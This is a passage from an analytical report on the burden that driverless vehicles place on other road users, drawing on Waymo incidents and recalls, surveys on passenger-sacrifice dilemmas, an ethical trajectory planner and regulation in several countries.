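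Waymo attributed the stoppage mainly to a surge in requests for remote assistance, in which a person guides a vehicle through a situation its software may not handle. The company had 70 operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. If 1,500 vehicles requested help at once and each request took one operator a minute, the last vehicle would wait about 21 minutes. Vehicles running the same software can all stop for the same reason, which doesn't usually happen with separate human drivers. A yearly average would barely reflect a night like this, so a company should also report the burden in its worst hours.

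On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) cites a New York Times report that robotaxis blocked intersections as the crowd went home, leaving some people stuck behind them for over three hours. Crowds that large cause gridlock even without robotaxis, so the burden is only the delay beyond what ordinary taxis would have caused. Nobody seems to have measured that extra delay.

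The evidence on transit consists of single events. CNN (2026) showed a Waymo vehicle that had driven onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, where its passenger got out unhurt. Such events may be rare, but one can outweigh many bad merges. If a stalled car holds up a tram with 100 passengers for six minutes, they lose 36,000 seconds in total, as much as the extra delay from 90,000 merges in the invented comparison.

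### Emergency crews

During the blackout, a San Francisco 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Since July 1, 2026, a California law has required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, complained that crews who have to move the vehicles are becoming "default roadside assistance." KQED also reports that, the day before the hearing, a Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

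The problem goes beyond one city. On July 8, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and cones. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. Its letter is evidence that the problem recurs, but it includes no counts, so it doesn't show how often driverless vehicles block ambulances.

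A city could find that out from its own records. Dispatch systems already log when an ambulance sets off and arrives. Crews would only need to note when a vehicle obstructed them, for how long, and whether anyone was driving it. Human drivers block ambulances too, and according to the regulator's letter, they can face fines and even jail for it.

### CNN's investigation of Waymo

In June 2026, CNN published an analysis of about 1,200 Waymo incidents, drawn from calls for service, police reports and city council meetings. It found hundreds of cases in which the vehicles mishandled everyday situations and put people at risk. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, lists close calls with pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. A cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries she says she suffered in a collision with Waymo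 vehicles blocking a bike lane.

CNN calls the 1,200 incidents a snapshot, and they don't give a real rate per mile. Dividing them by the more than 170 million miles that Waymo's vehicles had driven by the end of 2025 gives about seven per million miles, but the incidents and the miles cover different periods. Federal and state rules also don't require Waymo to fully track near misses, so most near misses probably never reached a public record. On the other hand, people may be quicker to report a driverless car than a human driver who did the same thing.

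Waymo replied that it completes more than half a million rides a week, nearly all of them uneventful. That is a fair point about its passengers' experience, but a ride that is uneventful for them can still delay the driver behind. Arizona lawmakers proposed that companies report near misses to regulators, which would have helped supply the missing numbers, but according to Maxwell the bill failed to advance.

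### The freeway restriction and the recalls

The freeway incidents are better documented because Waymo had to file recall papers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the papers for the second recall listed 4,488 vehicles.

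| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six incidents in Phoenix, with vehicles driving past ramp closure signs into construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven vehicles drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software, and resumes freeway driving on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
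| November 9 | Three more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files the second freeway recall |

The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless vehicles in the state, called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety." In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department's spokesperson attributes the order to vehicles repeatedly entering zones where people were working, despite the corrective measures taken after May.

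Another incident contributed to the order. The highway patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so debris could be cleared, and a Waymo vehicle looked for a way past. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes the vehicle edging toward a gap and hesitating until officers closed the gap with their cars. Potter dates the incident to November 6, while Rivers puts it a day after three vehicles entered a construction zone.

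Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy and that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

Automated vehicles can burden other road users without hitting them. Road workers rely on closed lanes staying empty, so a car driving through one at speed takes away their safety margin even if it hits no one. To turn the eleven autumn incidents into a rate, a regulator would need to know how many closures the vehicles approached. One incident in 100 closures would be alarming, while one in 100,000 might be better than human drivers manage. Even without that number, the incidents show that the June update did not solve the problem.

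### Perception, rules or priorities

A vehicle may drive into a construction zone because its reward gives too little weight to the workers, because it didn't recognize the zone, or because it applied a traffic rule wrongly. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because companies don't publish their rewards.

The first freeway recall is unusual in naming priorities as a possible cause. According to the filing, vehicles entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, because they did not recognize the zone, or both. The two causes can be closely connected. Suppose a planner assigns a cost of 30 to the hazard in its own lane and 100 to driving in a closed lane, and it believes with probability $p$ that the next lane is closed. It moves over if

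$$100\,p < 30$$

so it enters whenever $p$ is below 0.3. If the lane really is closed but the cones are hard to see and $p$ is 0.2, the vehicle drives in. Better perception would fix this by raising $p$. Raising the cost of a closed lane to 200 would also fix it, because the threshold would fall to 0.15. Waymo's June remedy did both, improving recognition and giving construction zones more priority over other hazards.

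| Event | Likely failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramp closures | Perception | The filing states that the vehicles did not recognize the signs |
| Bay Area cones | Perception, priorities or both | The filing names both |
| Moving off while a school bus was still loading | Rule-following | The vehicles had stopped or were stopping for the bus |
| Stalling in the blackout | Caution and too little remote help | Waymo's explanation at the hearing |
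| Trying to pass the police | Unknown | Video shows only the behavior |

The school bus entry comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which vehicles set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. The vehicles had reacted to the bus, so a failure to see it can't be the whole explanation. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the remedy had worked, because most of the known violations came after it. The article also describes a second November recall, which followed a collision that looks more like a failure of memory than a lack of consideration, because the vehicle had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view.

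Someone with access to the software can separate the causes by replaying the event in simulation with the lane closure entered directly into the planner's input. If the vehicle then stays out of the lane, the problem was perception; otherwise, it lies in the planner's rules or reward. Recall documents could include the result of this test without revealing the reward.

Waymo told CNN that its vehicles choose the safest option when they are uncertain, which can mean stopping. Stopping may well be safest for the passenger and nearby pedestrians, but not for a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind the car. Designers have to decide whether the safest option should account for that patient's safety.

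### Weighing the burden against injuries avoided

The argument for accepting some burden is that automated vehicles injure fewer people. Waymo says its vehicles have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. In March 2026, KQED reported Waymo's figure for San Francisco as an 88% reduction. Waymo told CNN in June that the reduction was 13-fold, or about 92%, and Rivers reports that the company's figure was 95% by September. Waymo cites peer-reviewed research to support its claim that its vehicles are better than human drivers at avoiding injuries.

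Pricing both the burden and the safety benefit allows a rough comparison. With time at $18 an hour and a forced hard brake at 3 cents, as in the earlier pricing example, the extra burden over 1,000 merges is $2.00 for delay and $0.30 for braking. At one such merge per mile, that is 0.23 cents per mile. If human drivers would have 20 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles, a 92% reduction would avoid 18.4 of them. If avoiding one is worth $1 million, the benefit is 18.4 cents per mile, or 80 times the burden.

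The burden falls on people outside the vehicle, so it is fairer to ask whether they benefit too. If only a quarter of the avoided harm would have fallen on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, their benefit would be 4.6 cents per mile, still 20 times what they lose. A single percentage for all crashes doesn't show the real share, so companies should report injuries avoided by type of road user, just as they should report delay. The vehicles still hurt people outside them. In January 2026 one struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies are investigating.

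On these assumptions, the harm from a little extra delay at merges is small compared with the benefit of the injuries avoided. Obstructing an ambulance could do much more harm. If one obstruction raises a patient's risk of death by one percentage point, it costs $116,000 at $11.6 million per death, which cancels the injury benefit of about 630,000 miles of driving. About 270 such obstructions would cancel the benefit of 170 million miles. The real number is probably well below that, but nobody outside the companies can check, which is a strong reason to count obstructions.

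Even when the total is favorable, the company should remove any burden it can without making anyone less safe. For example, a vehicle can avoid crashes without blocking a fire engine or leaving a dispatcher on hold. Other burdens are harder to remove because the behavior that causes them also improves safety. A vehicle that brakes early whenever a pedestrian might step out will sometimes brake when no one steps out, and the driver behind has to brake too. In that case, the company should measure delays and injuries at several levels of caution and look for the point where more braking delays people without preventing more injuries.

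## Protecting occupants or minimizing harm to everyone

Reducing the burden on other road users sometimes delays a vehicle's occupants by a few seconds or, less often, makes them less safe. Much of the debate about this conflict concerns its most extreme form, a crash in which the vehicle can save either its passenger or several people outside it. Such crashes are rare, but surveys about them suggest why people might want others to own cars that minimize total harm but not buy one themselves.

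### Six surveys about sacrificing the passenger

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. *Science* published the work the next year. In the typical scenario, an automated car is about to run over several pedestrians and can save them only by killing its passenger. The table's ratings and points go up to 100.

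| Survey | People | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Should the car kill one passenger or ten pedestrians? | 76% thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral |
| 2 | 451 | Does the number of pedestrians saved matter, from 1 to 100? | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | Would you buy the car if you and a family member might be the ones to die? | Median likelihood 19, compared with 50 for a car that protects its passengers |
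| 4 | 267 | How many points does a car that sacrifices its passenger to save ten people deserve? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 as other people's car, 33 as one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average agreement below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car under such a law? | Median likelihood 21, compared with 59 without the law |

People approved of the sacrifice even when they imagined being in the car. When they imagined a family member in the car with them, they still rated the morality of the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale (95% confidence interval 54 to 66). The fourth survey shows the conflict most clearly, because the same people rated the same car in three roles and gave it lower ratings only as something to buy.

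Participants were also reluctant to make the sacrifice compulsory. In the fifth survey, they rated it about equally moral for a human driver and for a car, with a median rating of 70. But their average support for legally requiring it was low even for a car that would save ten people, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. A pedestrian is safer if the cars around her minimize total deaths, while a passenger is safer if her own car puts her safety above everyone else's. Most people are pedestrians at some times and passengers at others, so they have reason to want other people's cars to minimize total deaths and their own car to protect them. If everyone buys a car on that basis, all the cars on the road will put their own passengers first.

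Governments often solve such problems by requiring everyone to cooperate, as with childhood vaccination. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that requiring automated cars to minimize deaths could backfire if it made people postpone buying automated cars, which are safer. Suppose human drivers cause 10,000 deaths a year, automated cars would cause 1,000, and automated cars that minimize deaths would cause 990. If the requirement delayed the switch to automated cars by one year, about 9,000 more people would die. The requirement would then save 10 lives a year, so it would take about 900 years to make up for the delay.

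### The same dilemma in everyday driving

This kind of dilemma can arise without a crash. Suppose a considerate car lets people merge and leaves room for the driver behind, which adds 2 minutes a day to its owner's travel and saves other people 5 minutes in total. Assume that everyone owns a car and that the time saved is spread evenly. The table shows one owner's daily gain in minutes, compared with a world with no considerate cars.

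| Her own car | Everyone else's car is self-interested | Everyone else's car is considerate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0 | +5 |
| Considerate | −2 | +3 |

If everyone adopts the considerate car, each person gains 5 minutes from other people's cars and loses 2 to their own, for a net gain of 3. But an owner who switches back keeps the 5 minutes and no longer loses the 2, so she is 2 minutes better off whatever other people do. If everyone switches back for this reason, no one gains any time.

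Even when some owners choose considerate cars, each owner still saves time by choosing a self-interested one. When a share $f$ of the other cars is considerate, a considerate owner gains $5f - 2$ minutes a day compared with a world without such cars, so she is better off once $f$ is above 40%. The owner of a self-interested car gains 2 minutes more than she does. If time is worth $18 an hour, those 2 minutes are worth 60 cents, so charging self-interested cars more than 60 cents a day would make the considerate car the better choice.

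People may accept such a rule more easily than one about sacrificing passengers, because nobody's life is at stake and an owner may hardly notice losing 2 minutes. People without cars would gain most, since a cyclist benefits from every car that follows the rule and gives up nothing.

### How far to trust the survey answers

The most common objection to sacrifice scenarios is that they almost never happen. Bonnefon and colleagues reply that with millions of automated cars, even very unlikely events will occur, and that engineers have to program some response in any case. They are right, but the weights that determine how much room a planner gives a cyclist can also determine what it does when every option ends in a crash, so engineers do not need a separate rule about whom to sacrifice.

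It is less clear that the answers predict what people would buy. Participants were not choosing a real car or spending money, and the researchers had just asked them to imagine their own deaths. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018), which compares first-person with third-person scenarios, warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys because they may not reflect the real situation. Bonnefon and colleagues also caution that the large gap in the sixth survey reflects opinion at the start of a new debate and may not last.

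Actual customers may care more about other things. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, notes that Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced early in 2026 that they would stop offering systems that take over the driving in limited conditions, because of high costs and low demand. Waymo's passengers also ride without knowing how the vehicles would weigh their lives against a pedestrian's. This suggests that many riders don't ask, but it doesn't refute the surveys, since nobody has advertised a robotaxi that would sacrifice its passenger.

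The answers also depend on how many people the passenger's death would save and on who else is in the car. Approval in the second survey was only 23% when the death would save one person. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reexamines the surveys and points out that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimizes deaths. Most cars carry only one person, so the conflict may be milder than the main survey figures suggest. But a parent usually buys one car for all trips, and she may choose it with her children in mind.

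Experiments that put people at the wheel avoid some of these problems. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) used virtual reality, and its participants' choices mostly fitted the principle of minimizing total harm, which agrees with the moral judgments in the surveys. Manufacturers can't infer from this what people would pay for, because no one's life was at risk in the simulator.

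A book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argues that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save in a crash. Hölzer (2025), reviewing the book in *Enter Technico*, calls this conclusion "a hard pill to swallow." The public might find it easier to decide how cars should share out small risks, and that decision would affect every trip.

### From choosing victims to sharing out risk

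In the survey scenarios, someone is certain to die. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions involve probabilities, and ask whether a car should swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle, given that the car's passenger is more likely to survive than the rider. Suppose hitting the motorcycle had a 50% chance of killing the rider, and hitting the wall had a 5% chance of killing the passenger. Many people who would refuse to sacrifice the passenger might accept exposing her to that risk.

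Ordinary driving involves the same kind of choice, with much lower stakes. A car that moves half a meter to the left as it passes a cyclist lowers the cyclist's risk and raises the risk to people in oncoming traffic. The European Commission's expert group on automated vehicles treats crash dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this idea into a working planner. At each moment it repeats four steps:

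1. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user.
2. It sorts them into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is available only if nothing better exists.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best available level, adding up risk, comfort and progress. If no trajectory is fully valid, only risk counts.
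4. It carries out the start of the cheapest trajectory and plans again.

The maximum can rule out a maneuver. If overtaking a cyclist would be too risky, the car stays behind her, no matter how much time overtaking would save its passenger.

### How the planner estimates risk

For each road user, risk is the probability of a collision, $p$, times the harm it would do, $H$. The planner takes the highest value along the trajectory:

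$$R = \max_t\; p_t\, H_t$$

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the chance of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated it from US crash records, using separate formulas for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

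Harm depends mostly on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. Let $u$ be how fast road users $A$ and $B$ are moving relative to each other when they collide. If their masses are $m_A$ and $m_B$, the change for $A$ is

$$\Delta v_A = u \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

If their speeds are $v_A$ and $v_B$ and their directions differ by an angle $\alpha$, then

$$u = \sqrt{(v_A - v_B\cos\alpha)^2 + (v_B\sin\alpha)^2}$$

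Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car driving at 10 m/s hits a cyclist from behind. She is riding at 5 m/s, and she and her bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms. The collision changes her speed by 4.7 m/s and the car's by 0.3 m/s. A planner that counted only the risk to the car's occupants would give this collision almost no weight.

### Combining total risk, equality and the worst-off

The planner's cost for risk has four parts:

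$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

(The published formula repeats $J_B$ in the last place, but the accompanying explanation makes clear that $J_R$ belongs there.)

- $J_B$ is the average risk across all road users, so it rises with total risk.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- $J_M$ is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1.
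- $J_R$ adds up the risks of people who are partly responsible for the danger, each multiplied by a share $r_i$ between 0 and 1.

Protecting occupants can conflict with minimizing harm to everyone. In this invented example, a car can pass close to a cyclist or move far into the oncoming lane to pass. Risks are in millionths.

| | Pass closely | Pass widely |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant's risk | 1 | 4 |
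| Cyclist's risk | 8 | 2 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 4 |
| Average risk | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Average difference between two people | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Greatest possible harm, from 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A planner that protects only its occupant passes the cyclist closely. A planner that minimizes total risk does the same, because the total is slightly lower that way, even though the cyclist then bears almost all of it. If average risk and equality have the same weight, the close pass has a cost of 8.3 and the wide pass a cost of 4.7, so the car passes widely.

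Equality can't be the only goal, however. A plan that gave all three people a risk of 8 would be perfectly equal, but it would leave the cyclist no safer than in the close pass and put the other two at greater risk.

The worst-off term favors the close pass, because a head-on crash would do more harm than brushing the cyclist. It could also outweigh the other two terms combined. With $\gamma = 1$, the two plans differ by 0.3 on this term and by less than 0.00001 on the others. Even with $\gamma = 10$, the difference on the worst-off term is about 0.006. Equal weights therefore don't give the principles equal influence, which is the same unit problem that arises with SVO angles.

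### Discounting people who caused the danger

Geisslinger and colleagues include the responsibility term because they think it fair that people who create a danger should bear more of it, and because they hope to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. Drivers also get a small share of responsibility simply for being in heavy, fast vehicles, which shifts protection toward pedestrians and cyclists.

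The idea has serious drawbacks. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a planner can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running from danger. They also hold the vehicle behind responsible for a rear-end collision. In the merge example, a simple version of that rule would discount the following driver's risk just after the automated vehicle had cut in front of her. Designers should make an exception for cut-ins, as the BehaviorBench benchmark does when it assigns fault.

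The formula has a problem as well. The average in $J_B$ divides each person's risk by the number of road users $n$, but the sum in $J_R$ doesn't. Together, the two terms give person $i$'s risk a weight of

$$w_B\left(\frac{1}{n} - r_i\right)$$

With three road users and a responsibility of 0.5, this is negative, so these two terms would reward the planner for putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues intend the shared weight $w_B$ to prevent this. Dividing $J_R$ by $n$ as well would fix it.

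### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some built to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimized only its own vehicle's risk and a standard one that did not account for risk. They weighted the principles equally, except for responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users didn't react to the vehicle.

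Judged by the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner kept the vehicle's own risk close to the selfish planner's and significantly cut the risk to others, above all to pedestrians and cyclists. It shifted some risk to the vehicle, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than the vehicle's rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than people in cars, since any collision hurts them more.

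If this holds on real roads, protecting people outside the vehicle would harm occupants much less than the sacrifice scenarios suggest. The simulated crashes support that conclusion less clearly, because there were few of them and the total harm to people outside the vehicle was similar for the ethical and selfish planners. The results also depend on the planner's own risk model and on simulated traffic that couldn't brake or swerve in response.

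The planner's objective includes injuries but not other people's time. Its progress and comfort terms cover only the automated vehicle, so it incurs no penalty for delaying the follower, and her hard braking matters only if it changes the estimated collision risk. To make the vehicle considerate, a designer would have to add a courtesy term.

### Who should set the balance

Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend particular weights. They want all road users to agree on the weights, but also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose differently. Bonnefon and colleagues name consumers, manufacturers and governments as the groups that might decide. Fleet operators and insurers could also decide.

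Buyers have the clearest conflict of interest. They may like a gentle, defensive ride, but surveys of buyers suggest that they would choose a car that puts them first. If they can adjust the setting, a buyer who knowingly picks one that is more dangerous for others seems partly responsible for any resulting harm.

Manufacturers have to sell to those buyers, so competition pushes them in the same direction. Only they know exactly what the reward contains. A manufacturer chooses in advance, with time to think, for every car it sells, so it is fair to expect a better justification from it than from a driver who swerves in an instant to save herself.

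Fleet operators recover some of the time they give up, because some of the cars they let in are their own. In the everyday example, an operator that runs a share $s$ of the traffic gives up 2 minutes and gets back $5s$ of the 5 minutes gained. It would choose considerate cars for selfish reasons alone if $s$ were above 40%. With 10% of the traffic, it would recover only half a minute.

Insurers care about people outside the car to the extent that they have to compensate them. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable to crash victims even when software was driving, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages conclude that this protects victims fully. Insurers and manufacturers have yet to settle who ultimately pays. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to show that they can pay damages for injuries, deaths and property damage that their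 vehicles cause. These rules give companies a financial reason to avoid hitting people but little reason to avoid delaying them, since a driver who brakes in time to avoid a crash has no injury to claim for.

Regulators are best placed to solve the social dilemma, because a rule that binds everyone removes the advantage of switching back to a car that favors its occupants. They could set a maximum risk to people outside the car and a minimum weight for courtesy in its reward, then let companies compete on everything else. The surveys give regulators reason to explain such a rule in terms of everyday risk and delay, and to check that it doesn't slow the adoption of safer cars.

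### Official guidance and current law

Official ethics guidance supports considering risks to people outside the vehicle. Geisslinger and colleagues report that the European Commission's expert group wants pedestrians and cyclists to have a level of protection similar to other road users', and that Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for "balancing risks." Neither specifies how much weight to give the risks to each group.

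Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 1909), has covered driverless vehicles since 2021. Their accident-avoidance systems must aim to prevent and reduce harm, and must put human life above everything else. If a danger to someone's life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics. When a vehicle has to stop, it must choose a place that is as safe as possible for occupants, other road users and third parties. It must also refuse a maneuver its remote supervisor proposes if the maneuver would endanger anyone in traffic or nearby.

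These provisions don't put occupants' lives ahead of other people's. They also don't specify whether a vehicle may endanger one person to save several, or how much extra risk its occupants should accept to protect a cyclist. The act requires the vehicle's keeper to store data from near-crashes and unplanned swerves, which could help authorities measure the burden on others.

**European Union.** The EU followed Germany with its own regulation in August 2022, according to Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that the EU still limits approval of vehicles that can drive themselves without supervision to small series of up to 1,500.

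The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and roads safer overall. The government's draft principles, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), go further in protecting people outside the vehicle. Vehicles should minimize risk to occupants and other road users while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group," and should be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people. A fleet that prevented 50 deaths among car occupants but caused 5 more among cyclists would save 45 lives overall, but might still fail the draft principles if the added risk to cyclists counted as disproportionate.

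Waymo's published figures suggest that a fleet can meet such a standard. The UK document cites the company's findings that, over 56.7 million miles in the US, its vehicles had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists than human drivers would have had. The UK principles are not yet final. The consultation ran until September 9, and the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

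California requires manufacturers to certify that their automated vehicles follow traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to make "the vehicle's occupants and/or other road users" safer. This exception covers people outside the vehicle, but it doesn't specify what a vehicle should do when breaking a rule would make its occupants safer and someone else less safe.

California relies more on oversight. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let police issue notices to companies for moving violations and let the department limit a fleet's size, speed or location. Months later, the department barred Waymo from freeways. Companies must also report stalled vehicles and hard braking. The braking reports appear to cover only the automated vehicle's own braking, so the state may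 never find out when one cuts in and the driver behind has to brake hard.
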